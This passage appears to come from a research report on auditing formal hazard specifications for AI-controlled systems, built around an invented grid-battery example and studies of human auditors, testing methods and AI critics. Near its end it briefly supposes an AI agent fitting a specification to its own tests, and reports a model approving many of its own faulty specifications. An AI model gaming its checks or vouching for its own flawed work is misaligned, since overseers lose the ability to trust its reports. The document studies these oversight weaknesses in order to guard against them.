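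The method of Hawkins and colleagues relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" set outside the method. They say this is hard to define, partly because people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous machine than from one with a human operator, so matching the human-operated machine's safety record may not be enough. Autonomy also brings new risks to weigh against its benefits, and raises ethical and legal questions. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, similarly include the acceptable level of performance among the choices developers make when they define and test a system.

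The utility might propose a number, a regulator might set a minimum standard, and an insurer might ask for something stricter. The neighbours bear much of the risk but often have the least say. In its thesis, ARIA planned to fund two to four social science teams to develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to set acceptable risk thresholds and decide whether to deploy a system. One reason Dalrymple gave for involving them is that a method for making AI systems certifiably obey any specification is itself risky if the people affected have not helped to write the specification.

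The choice also depends on how many systems there will be. A neighbour of one battery might accept a hazardous event once in 1,000 years, but a country with 10,000 such batteries would average ten a year. The utility can decide for its own battery, but only a public authority can set a limit for all of them.

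## How reliably people can audit a specification

The approach depends on people being able to read a hazard specification and find its faults. Proofs and tests cannot find these faults, because both compare the AI system with the specification as written.

An auditor can fail in two ways. They can misread a rule in the specification, for example by thinking that a rule about the moment the battery starts up applies at all times. They can also fail to notice that a rule is missing, such as a limit on flammable gas.

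Papers on formal specification often claim that people can easily interpret logical rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for rules about time. They found 25, and none reported testing the claim on anyone except its own authors.

### Misreading a rule

Temporal logic has symbols for words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how people understand it after two of them went to a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to the notation. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some temporal logic, noticed the mistake.

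In the first study, students on a logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, were asked to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, put similar questions to people from a specialist symposium and to students new to the subject. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

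| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students before any lecture on the subject | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In every group, reading a formula was easier than writing one, which helps auditors. But if the researchers' 15% error rate applied independently to each of the four lines in the battery's hazard log, a researcher would read all four correctly only about 52% of the time. Real lines may be easier, because the surveys used questions that people had often gotten wrong before.

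Many respondents read or wrote formulas as if they contained the word "always" when they did not. In the standard notation, a formula without "always" applies only to the first moment, so "if a cell is below 0 °C, the battery does not charge" would protect the cells only at start-up. An auditor who made this mistake would approve a nearly useless rule.

Students also misread "until". The formula for "charging stays off until the cell is warm" requires the cell to become warm eventually, which about half of the 2021 students overlooked. If the cell never warmed, a battery that correctly kept charging off would violate the formula, so the engineers might reject a safe design.

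Practice helps, but experienced people still make mistakes. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with 120 people who knew Z, another specification language, including 22 professionals from software companies. One question gave the rule that if a reactor's coolant is above its maximum temperature, the reactor's status is not OK. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to say what followed about the coolant. Nothing follows, since something else might be wrong with the reactor. On questions of this logical form, up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. When the reasoning ran forwards, as in going from hot coolant to a bad status, 98% of answers were right.

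In this experiment, people who saw realistic names scored 90%, while those who saw only colours and shapes scored 79%. But on many tasks in the other experiments, people with abstract names did better. Familiarity with batteries may therefore help an auditor with some rules and mislead them on others. Vinter (1998) concludes in *Evaluating formal specifications* that biases known from everyday reasoning also affect reasoning about formal specifications.

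Different participants often made the same mistake. In a pilot study, every participant mistranslated the same simple piece of specification. Vinter and colleagues warn that project teams may overlook such shared errors in peer review, so adding a second auditor may help less than expected.

Siu and colleagues summarise a more favourable result from a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer. Students on a specification course correctly interpreted the symbols of Z 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and operations that the specification defined incompletely 63% of the time.

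### Judging what the rules allow

An auditor who understands every rule must still decide whether the rules together prevent harm. Siu and colleagues tested this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. They recruited 62 adults, mostly from the general public. Thirteen of the 62 were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw a map and a set of rules that limited the routes a blue team could plan. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. The participant chose one of three answers: every permitted route wins, no route satisfies the rules, or some permitted route loses. Each person did practice questions with feedback and then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. They earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the top score.

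The rules were in signal temporal logic, which attaches times to conditions. A simple invented example is:

F[0,20](at the flag) and G[0,20](distance to red ≥ 2)

F means "at some time" and G means "at every time", so blue must reach the flag by step 20 and stay at least two squares from red until then. These rules do not guarantee a win, because they allow a route that takes the flag straight home but also one that takes the flag and walks into a red player at step 21.

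Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "every permitted route wins" to every question would have scored about 50%.

The participants accepted rule sets more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. This habit is particularly dangerous in an audit because a faulty specification usually permits plenty of safe behaviour too.

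Siu and colleagues also varied the format, presenting rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English text but did not score significantly better with it. Rule length and nesting depth made no significant difference either, although all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Format may matter more to people who write rules. In an experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants wrote compliance rules, which were more often correct overall with ready-made patterns than with temporal logic.

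Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28). However, the 13 people who had it were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Across all participants, confidence was only very slightly higher for correct answers. Auditors therefore could not safely save time by rechecking only the lines they felt unsure about.

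### Working through examples

In a follow-up experiment, reported in a paper also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases in a similar game, where the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Participants could answer only valid or invalid, and the rules were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols.

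Some participants only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Others first had to draw routes that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one group of these participants, software also rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
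| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was 65%, and only 32% of answers to the hardest question were right. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules, so some participants had misread them. But reading the rules correctly was not enough, because people who wrongly approved an invalid rule set were especially likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. Drawing three winning routes does not rule out a losing one, which would be enough to prove the rules faulty. One participant looked for a losing route by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An auditor of the battery could similarly imagine a scheduler that tries to start a fire while obeying the specification.

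The 65% in this experiment can't be compared directly with the 45% in the earlier one, because random guessing would score 50% in this experiment, which had two possible answers, and 33% in the earlier one, which had three. As a rough correction, if people knew the answer in some cases and guessed at random in the rest, they would have known it in 17.5% of cases in the earlier experiment and 30% in this one. Even the corrected figures aren't a fair comparison, because the games and rules were different and Hurley and colleagues excluded the people who gave up.

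They also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rule sets. But Siu and colleagues point to a bias towards acceptance in Vinter's work and saw a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from the 2022 survey of students and researchers, so the evidence for this bias is mixed. Low accuracy is a more consistent finding. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most operational uses. They cite Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, for the claim that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them.

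### Noticing a missing hazard

In both game experiments, a rule set could be invalid because it lacked a necessary restriction, such as one that kept blue away from red after step 20, so participants had to notice a kind of omission. But they knew exactly what counted as losing. Their task was equivalent to checking whether the battery's rules are strict enough to keep every cell below 60 °C.

An auditor of a hazard specification must also look for hazards it omits, such as causes of fire other than overheating. Nobody can give the auditor a complete list to compare it against, because the audit is supposed to check whether the list is complete. None of the experiments with formulas, Z specifications or grid games measured how often people notice a hazard that no one has mentioned.

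The closest evidence comes from the hospital studies, in which separate teams listed very different risks for the same work. But those teams were writing lists, and checking a finished one may be easier, because it leaves more time to look for gaps, or harder, because it can anchor the reader to the hazards already on it.

The games may have been harder than an audit of the battery in one respect, because participants had to work out everything that a set of interacting rules allowed. If a specification lists the hazards themselves, such as "no cell above 60 °C", the auditor can consider one line at a time and leave the combinations to the verification software. The auditor loses this advantage if the specification only restricts commands, for example "charge at no more than half power when a fan has stopped". The auditor then has to work out whether half power is low enough to prevent overheating,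 which depends on the weather, the other fans and the age of the cells.

The evidence is also limited because most people in the two game experiments were not engineers. They worked alone for one short session, without the simulators and analysis tools a professional would use, and could lose only a small payment if they were wrong. Real auditors would know the equipment and could discuss it with colleagues. Siu and colleagues therefore say that their results do not directly predict how people would perform in real robot validation.

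Other features of the experiments probably made the task easier. The opponents never moved, the rules fitted on a screen, and the participants knew that some rule sets were faulty. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle to check rules against such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with vaguer goals like "watch out for nearby cyclists". This is plausible, but it is a guess about a different task and different people. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that audits work, but they do not give a detection rate that the utility could use in its safety case.

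### Specifications drafted by AI

AI models now draft formal specifications, so people have more to read and less to write. Some recent studies include human participants, but they don't measure how reliably people can audit a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated specifications for 14 functions from real software. They rated the AI tool's specifications about as highly as the reference versions, with no significant difference. The AI tool's specifications may have been good, or the students may have missed the faults in them. A test with planted errors would have distinguished these two explanations.

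*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that seven master's students succeeded in 85.7% of tasks when an AI tool helped them write specifications. Success meant that a program checker accepted the result and the supplied tests passed. Those tests gave the students a guide to what the specification should say, which the auditor of a new system lacks.

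A study of faulty programs in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to omissions. The researchers translated faulty programs from two AI models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, into precise English. Two experienced programmers then judged that a reader could recognise 156 of 191 DeepSeek bugs and 169 of 203 Claude bugs from the English alone, or more than four-fifths of each.

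This is an upper limit on what a reader might catch, because the programmers had the error messages and test cases and so already knew that something was wrong. An auditor reading the same English for the first time would have to notice the problem without that help.

Among the bugs that a reader could recognise, 44% to 47% arose because the original request left something out. For example, a model might discard records that the user expected to keep. The English description then mentions this, and the user can object. A hazard specification gives the auditor less evidence of an omission. If the battery's engineers forget about gas, the specification doesn't mention it.

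### What would count as a reliable audit

In a safety case, a reliable audit should mean one with a measured detection rate for stated kinds of error. The rate should be measured with auditors whose training is similar to that of the actual auditors, working on similar documents in the same format and with the same amount of time. Signatures from qualified reviewers don't establish this rate, because they only show who read the specification.

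In *The Human in Formal Methods*, Krishnamurthi and Nelson describe a way to score students' tests and examples that would also suit auditors. They treat a set of tests as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and faulty. Recall is the share of faulty programs that the tests reject, and precision is the share of rejected programs that are faulty. Auditors should be scored on both, because an auditor who rejected every specification would have perfect recall.

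The examiner must know the right answer to calculate either number. Krishnamurthi and Nelson observe that teachers usually do, while people who write a new specification in industry rarely have a correct version to compare it with. A human expert's version is not a safe substitute. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), an automated check accepted human-written specifications for only 30.5% of the benchmark's problems, and AI-written ones for 36%. The check relied on an AI model and may have been wrong. The utility could avoid the problem by planting errors in a specification and counting how many its auditors find.

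The required rate depends on how much work the audit does in the safety case. Suppose, with invented figures, that one draft specification in five omits a serious hazard, and that auditors approve 90% of sound drafts. If they catch 60% of the faulty ones, the chance that an approved draft is faulty is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%.

The audit has only halved the doubt about the list of hazards. The earlier calculation for the battery assumed that reviewers were 98% confident in the list. At 90% confidence, the figure for missing hazards rises from about 0.0005 to 0.0021 per year, twice the target for the whole system. To reach 98%, the auditors would have to catch about 93% of the faulty drafts.

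To show with 95% confidence that auditors catch at least 93% of planted faults, the utility would need them to find 42 in a row. It should test the auditors as a team, since two auditors may miss the same faults.

Each kind of error also needs its own test. The utility might change 60 °C to 90 °C in one copy of the specification, remove the word "always" from another and delete the line about gas from a third. People who reliably notice the altered temperature may still miss the deleted line about gas.

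A good score on deleted hazards would probably overstate how well auditors can find the omissions that matter most. The utility can only delete hazards that somebody has already thought of, and auditors may know these from training or from other batteries. They will probably find it harder to notice a hazard that nobody in the industry has recognised yet.

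## Methods that make the audit more reliable

For most verified software, the only check on the specification is a careful reading. Developers defend this by saying that specifications are short. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues examined six published systems whose developers had proved the code correct, including an Amazon encryption library and a file server. They found ten specification errors, at least one in each system. The encryption library's specification, for example, would have allowed a program that turned every message into a single zero byte.

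Several methods can find errors that readers overlook. They need different inputs, and each misses some kinds of error.

### Showing people what the rules allow

In the grid-game experiments, people judged rule sets correctly only 45% to 65% of the time, and many seem to have stopped looking once they found one good outcome. Software can help auditors search for bad outcomes. Engineers give it the specification and a model of the environment, and it generates situations that satisfy every rule. The auditor then looks for one that should be forbidden.

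Suppose a draft rule for the battery is "charging does not start while any cell is below 0 °C". The software might generate an example, which the rule allows, in which charging starts at night with the coldest cell at 1 °C and continues as that cell cools to −4 °C. Even an auditor who found no fault with the rule when reading it would probably object to this example.

The most useful situations are those in which two readings of a requirement give different answers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a tool that finds such situations for AI-written programs. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. He considers validating these specifications the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether they are right.

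Given the request "find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder generates several programs and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. The user then answers a simple question, such as whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", repeats don't count, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

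A similar tool could generate questions for the battery's engineers about the rule "disconnect if two thermometers read above 55 °C". For example, the rule does not specify whether the battery should disconnect if one thermometer reads 56 °C at 2 p.m. and soon cools, and another reads 57 °C ten minutes later.

The study was small, and its participants judged short programs rather than hazard specifications. The method is also limited, regardless of the number of participants, because software builds its situations from the quantities in the specification and the environment model. If neither includes flammable gas, no situation will show gas collecting in the container.

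### Testing the specification

In property-based testing, a programmer writes down a property a program should have, and software tries many random inputs to find one that violates the property. The method sometimes exposes faults in the requirements as well as in the program. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) report that the method found more than 200 faults in basic car software built to the AUTOSAR industry standard, including more than 100 inconsistencies in the standard itself.

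Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, apply the method directly to specifications. They start with a few test cases, each consisting of an input i and the output o that people intend. Write pre(i) if the specification covers input i, and post(i, o) if it accepts o as an answer. The software then checks three things:

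- pre(i) is true. Otherwise the specification does not cover the case, and the test shows nothing.
- post(i, o) is true. Otherwise the specification is too strong, because it rejects a correct answer.
- post(i, o′) is false for every other output o′. Otherwise the specification is too weak, because it accepts a wrong answer.

The software cannot try every wrong answer, but a single wrong answer that the specification accepts proves the specification is too weak. Random wrong answers seldom reveal this weakness, so the software mostly makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list.

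Feng and Sergey tried this on two published collections of human-written reference specifications. They found that 13 of 188 specifications in *Verina* (2025) and 18 of 104 in CLEVER were too weak, or about 10% overall. The maintainers of both collections acknowledged the errors. One task was to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number was absent. The specification also accepted −2 because it set no lower limit on the result.

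The true share of weak specifications in these collections may be higher, since the tests could have missed some. The tasks were small programming exercises, so the figure doesn't apply to hazard specifications. It does show that publication and expert review leave errors that a test can find with little effort. In a similar example from Lahiri, expert reviewers had labelled an AI-written specification "strong". It was supposed to describe the common elements of two lists, but it always accepted an empty list.

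A hazard specification needs a different version of the third check, because it usually permits many outputs. At 20 °C, for example, the battery may charge at any power up to its limit, or not at all. Feng and Sergey acknowledge this and suggest replacing the check with a more permissive one. The utility's engineers could list some situations they consider safe and some they consider hazardous, then use software to vary each slightly. If charging with the coldest cell at 5 °C is safe, the software lowers the temperature to −1 °C and checks that the specification now forbids charging.

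Another version uses proofs instead of random trials. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) had AI agents write small tests for verified algorithms from a standard textbook. For a sorting program, the agent must prove from the specification alone that the list [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. If the specification is too weak, no such proof exists. The first run exposed gaps in the specifications of 8 algorithms, while 44 others passed.

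One of the eight was a hash table, which stores data in a fixed number of slots. Its specification allowed every attempt to add data to fail, even when slots were free. If the battery's specification contained only prohibitions, it could have the same gap, because a scheduler that never charged or discharged the battery would satisfy it.

Swamy and Lahiri caution that the 44 specifications that passed may still have gaps, because small tests do not cover everything. An AI agent that writes both the specification and the tests could also fit one to the other, for example by specifying a sort that works only on lists of three numbers. They had not seen this happen, but as a precaution they suggest having separate agents write them and hiding the tests from the agent that writes the specification.

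When engineers have proved that a system meets its specification, they can test the specification by altering it. Goldweber and colleagues' software makes a rule slightly stricter and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the system satisfies a stricter rule than the written one, and people should ask whether they meant to allow the difference. For the battery, the proof might still succeed after the software lowers the limit from 60 °C to 50 °C. The extra ten degrees could be a deliberate margin or a typing error.

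Across all their tests, 61 altered rules survived in this way, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them false alarms. The file server's specification would have let two of the server's operations always return an error. Goldweber and colleagues had no special expertise in the server, but they needed only one to two hours to go from first reading its code to confirming this fault.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

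Engineers say that a system satisfies a rule vacuously when it does so only because the situation the rule describes never arises. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody makes a request.

A vacuity check lists the parts of a rule that make no difference in a given model of the system. The software replaces one part at a time, and a part has no effect if no replacement could make the rule false. The check takes at most about as long as an ordinary verification multiplied by the length of the rule.

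These faults are common in early drafts. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues add that such passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the surroundings. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial verification tools now check for vacuity as a standard step, but no equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work correctly.

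Readers do miss vacuous rules. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified financial contract that was already in use when the company Notional Finance discovered, in January 2022, that someone could spend the same money twice. Manual inspection had not caught that part of the specification was vacuous. The proof in *Containment Verification* had the same kind of fault, because it was about a record of tool calls that was always empty.

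*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the check to rules with time limits for physical systems. It also finds rules that are vacuous whatever the system does, sometimes because of another rule in the same specification. For instance, a specification might forbid any battery cell to exceed 60 °C and also require a vent fan to start if a cell reaches 70 °C. The fan rule never applies in a battery that obeys the limit. The engineers may still want it as a backup, so someone has to judge each warning.

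The check finds only parts that have no effect. If an engineer types 90 °C instead of 60 °C, the rule still restricts the battery, so it passes the check. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification with a similar fault. The program was meant to swap capital and small letters, but for a small letter the specification required only that the result be a capital, so "a" could become "Q". A verifier accepted the specification without errors.

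### Restricted English

People who read formal rules often imagine an "always" that isn't there. Restricted English prevents this by making the writer complete a fixed sentence, which software then translates into a formula. For the battery, the sentence might be:

[At all times / Only at start-up], if [condition], the battery shall [action] within [time].

The rule about frozen cells would become "At all times, if any cell is below 0 °C, the battery shall stop charging within one second". The writer has to choose when the rule applies and how fast the battery must respond, and the auditor can see both choices. If the writer leaves a slot empty, the software rejects the sentence.

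The evidence for this method is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, ready-made patterns helped people write correct rules, but indented English did not clearly help them judge rules. Restricted English should therefore help most with misread words and much less with working out what several rules allow together. Some rules also don't fit the template. For example, Dalrymple's requirement about harm compared with doing nothing involves two imagined runs of the world, and forcing it into the template would change its meaning.

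Languages built for a single field further reduce what people have to check. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the English text of internet standards into a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns each description into a provably correct program that reads the format. The system has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. People still have to check that the description matches the English standard, but they don't have to compare it with separately written code.

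### Reviewing changes

The battery's specification will change whenever the utility replaces cells or updates the software. Auditors can save time by reading only the lines that differ from the old version, but a small change in wording can have a large effect. If an engineer changes "no cell exceeds 60 °C" to "the average cell temperature does not exceed 60 °C", the new rule permits nine cells at 40 °C and a tenth at 200 °C.

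A better comparison shows which situations the old version forbade and the new one permits. Goldweber and colleagues did something similar when one of their altered rules survived. They studied only the difference between the two versions, which reduced a 22-line rule to a single condition. ARIA plans to build support for such comparisons into its tools. Ammann's thesis for the programme describes software that stores specifications as structured objects instead of text. When two people's changes conflict, the software identifies the constraint the changes violate as well as the lines that differ.

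A line can become wrong without being edited, and comparing versions will not reveal this. If the new cells are safe only up to 50 °C, for example, the old 60 °C limit is now dangerous. The auditors therefore also need a list of changes to the equipment and the surroundings, with the lines that depend on each change.

Errors can also hide one another. Goldweber and colleagues found three errors in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that keeps copies of a blockchain consistent when some computers are hostile. One ruled out actions that real attackers could take, and the other two made the specification too permissive. The errors roughly cancelled out, so the safety proof succeeded. When the researchers corrected only the first error, the proof failed. Engineers should therefore repeat every proof and test after a change, even if the change is clearly an improvement.

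Lahiri lists reviewing changes as an open problem. Someone who asks for one new behaviour usually wants everything else to stay the same, but rarely writes that down.

### How much extra reviewers help

With the invented figures used earlier, the battery's auditors need to catch about 93% of faulty drafts. A reviewer who catches 60% of them falls far short. If three such reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss a faulty draft is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%, which is just enough.

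Now suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because the whole industry shares a mistaken assumption, and that each reviewer catches 75% of the rest. One reviewer still catches 60%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But three reviewers miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 21%.

| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed if 20% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
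| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

If the other figures from the earlier calculation stay the same, a draft that three independent reviewers approve has about a 1.75% chance of being faulty. The risk from missing hazards is then about 0.0001 × 0.9825 + 0.02 × 0.0175 = 0.00045 events per year. With the shared blind spot, that chance rises to about 5.6% and the risk to 0.0001 × 0.944 + 0.02 × 0.056, or about 0.0012 events per year, which is more than the whole battery's allowance of 0.001.

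The utility cannot tell these two cases apart by testing each reviewer separately. It would have to plant errors in a specification and count how many two reviewers both miss. With 20 planted errors, the expected count is about three in one case and five in the other, so the utility would need to plant many more to be reasonably sure which case it is in.

Adding a different method can help more than adding another reviewer. Suppose an automatic test catches half of the errors that people can't see, and no others. Adding it to three reviewers would cut the share of missed errors from 21% to about 11%, while extra reviewers could never bring it below 20%.

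### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also show roughly how many real ones are left. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the battery's specification, and the auditors find 16 of them along with 12 real ones. If they find real errors at the same 80% rate, the specification started with 12 / 0.8 = 15 real errors, and 3 remain.

The estimate is rough because finding 16 of 20 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate from 56% to 94%. That range alone would put the number of remaining errors between about one and nine.

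The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose half were altered numbers, all of which the auditors found, and half were deleted lines, of which they found 60%. If 8 of the 12 real errors they found were omissions, the specification probably started with about 13 omissions, and about 5 remain. If the real errors are subtler than the planted ones, and the auditors catch only 40% of them, 18 real errors remain.

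Goldweber and colleagues judged their own tests by planting ten different errors in specifications for a sorting program. They wrote 21 small proofs to expose the errors. Together the proofs exposed all ten, although two exposed none. The same team planted the errors and wrote the proofs, so outsiders would probably do worse.

### AI critics

AI models can do much of the work that these methods require. Swamy and Lahiri say that writing proofs took too much labour for people to test specifications this way at scale until AI agents could write them. ARIA also funds Galois' *FVSpec*, which tests how well AI can verify ordinary software. It collected 11,039 property-based tests from real Python projects and used AI models to translate them into formal specifications.

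Part of ARIA's programme concerns how people and AI models can review such documents together. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct their attention to the decisions people need to make. Her thesis describes these as goals and includes no measurements of auditors using them.

An AI critic can also propose hazards that the specification omits. Given the specification and a description of the battery, it lists ways in which a battery that obeys every rule could still cause harm. Unlike a vacuity check, it can bring up gas when the specification never mentions it, because it has learned from text about other batteries. There is some evidence from software that such suggestions are useful. Lahiri reports that AI-written conditions on a program's output caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

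Many of the critic's suggestions will be wrong. When language models wrote complete HAZOP worksheets, only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. At that rate, the auditors would have to dismiss roughly two to four suggestions for every good one. This takes time, but people can use the suggestions without trusting the AI, because a program can confirm that a proposed scenario satisfies every rule and an engineer can judge whether it would cause harm.

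When an AI reports that it found nothing, people cannot check that report in the same way. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications that it had written itself and approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that concrete tests had shown to be faulty. A model that misunderstands a requirement when it writes a specification may misunderstand it again during the review, but the figure does not show how many of the 49 approvals had this cause. To find out, researchers would need to have a different model judge the same specifications, though that model might share some blind spots because AI models learn from much of the same text.

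People may also check a document less carefully once an AI has approved it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer working alone catches 60% of errors and an AI catches 75%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of errors get past both. If the engineer reads the AI's approval first and then catches only 20% of the errors it missed, 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% get past both. If the engineer signs whatever the AI approves, 25% do.

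Even in the last case they miss fewer errors than the engineer would alone. But the safety case may treat the two reviews as independent and put the share of errors that survive at only 10%, when it is really 25%. Siddique's model of AI drafts suggests that such effects could be large, though he assumed their size. Ammann's programme depends on AI agents being useful "without needing to be blindly trusted", but she concedes that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

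As with the hazard log, the utility can reduce deference to the AI by having its engineers finish their own work before they see the AI's. To measure how much deference weakens an audit, it could plant the same errors in two copies of a specification and give one group of auditors a false AI report that the document is sound. If the auditors without the report find 12 of 20 errors and those with it find 6, the safety case should use the lower figure for any audit in which people see the AI's verdict first.

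## The model of the environment behind the specification

Auditors could find every error in the battery's hazard specification and still approve an unsafe battery, because the specification does not describe what makes a cell hot. As with the insulin pump described earlier, engineers can prove from the scheduler's code that it never schedules more than 1 megawatt, but they cannot prove from the code that this limit keeps every cell below 60 °C, because temperature also depends on the cells, the fans and the weather.

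A proof that no cell overheats therefore holds only if the surroundings behave as the environment model describes. If the model omits clogged filters, a clogged filter can start a fire even though the proof is mathematically correct. In his 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple calls these models a "root of trust" for certification and requires teams of people to audit them. The engineers therefore need a modelling language that people can read and proof software can process.

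### What the auditors read

An environment model for the battery could consist of a few equations and a short list of assumptions, such as these invented ones:

| Part | Assumption | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | The outside air is above 23 °C on 40 days a year | Probability |
| Cells and cooling | Steady running at full power warms the cells to between 16 and 32 °C above the outside air | Range |
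| Grid | The supply to the fans can fail at any moment, for up to eight hours | Range |
| Prices | The price data can have any value | Range |
| People | Somebody may open the container door at any time | Range |

An auditor can question each row without seeing the scheduler. For example, a fire officer might ask why the longest power cut listed is eight hours when a storm could cut power for two days.

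The row on cooling stands for an equation. Heat from electrical resistance grows roughly with the square of the power, so after a few hours of steady running the cells settle at about

T = A + r × p²,

where A is the temperature of the outside air, p is the power as a fraction of full power, and r is the rise at full power. With clean filters r is 16 °C, and as the filters clog it can reach 32 °C.

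The row on prices doesn't reduce safety or add work. Prices affect the cells only through the power the scheduler chooses, so a proof that covers every possible price also covers mistaken and forged ones, and it doesn't require a model of the electricity market.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the only assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and probabilities, which AI may have helped write. Level 4 adds a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the safety rule holds in every possible world. One safety case can mix levels. Most of the battery's model would be at level 3, while the assumption about prices is close to level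 5.

Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft and self-driving car controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that modeling something as complex as an economy or an ecosystem will have to be done partly with machine learning. They warn that many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, which is a reason for people to audit them.

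### Allowing more than can happen

No model matches the world exactly, but a safety proof does not need an exact match. Let R be the set of ways the surroundings can actually behave, and M the set the model allows. If M contains everything in R, and the scheduler keeps the cells cool under every behaviour in M, then it also does so under every behaviour in R. Engineers call a model that allows everything in R a sound over-approximation.

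A safety proof needs a sound model of the environment, but not a complete one. In formal methods, a model is sound if every statement in it is true, and complete if people can deduce every truth from it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction can be true without giving the exact temperature.

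The cautious end of a range depends on the hazard. Suppose the outside air is at −5 °C and the battery has been discharging at half power for hours. If r is 32, the cells are at 3 °C, just warm enough to charge under the rule in the hazard log. If r is 16, they are at −1 °C, and charging would damage them. An engineer who kept only 32, to be careful about overheating, would miss the case where the cells are too cold to charge, so the model must allow the whole range.

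### Probabilities and ranges

Some uncertain quantities have known probabilities. For example, decades of weather records can show how often the air at the site exceeds 23 °C. The utility has no such records of how quickly dust clogs this battery's filters, so its engineers can defend a range for r but not a probability for each value in it. Ammann calls this second form of uncertainty non-determinism. In her 2026 thesis for ARIA, she uses the economists' term, Knightian uncertainty, and aims for a modelling language that handles both forms together.

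A proof treats them differently. It averages over quantities with known probabilities but has to hold for every value in a range:

P(too hot) ≤ the largest value of P(too hot if the rise is r), for r from 16 to 32.

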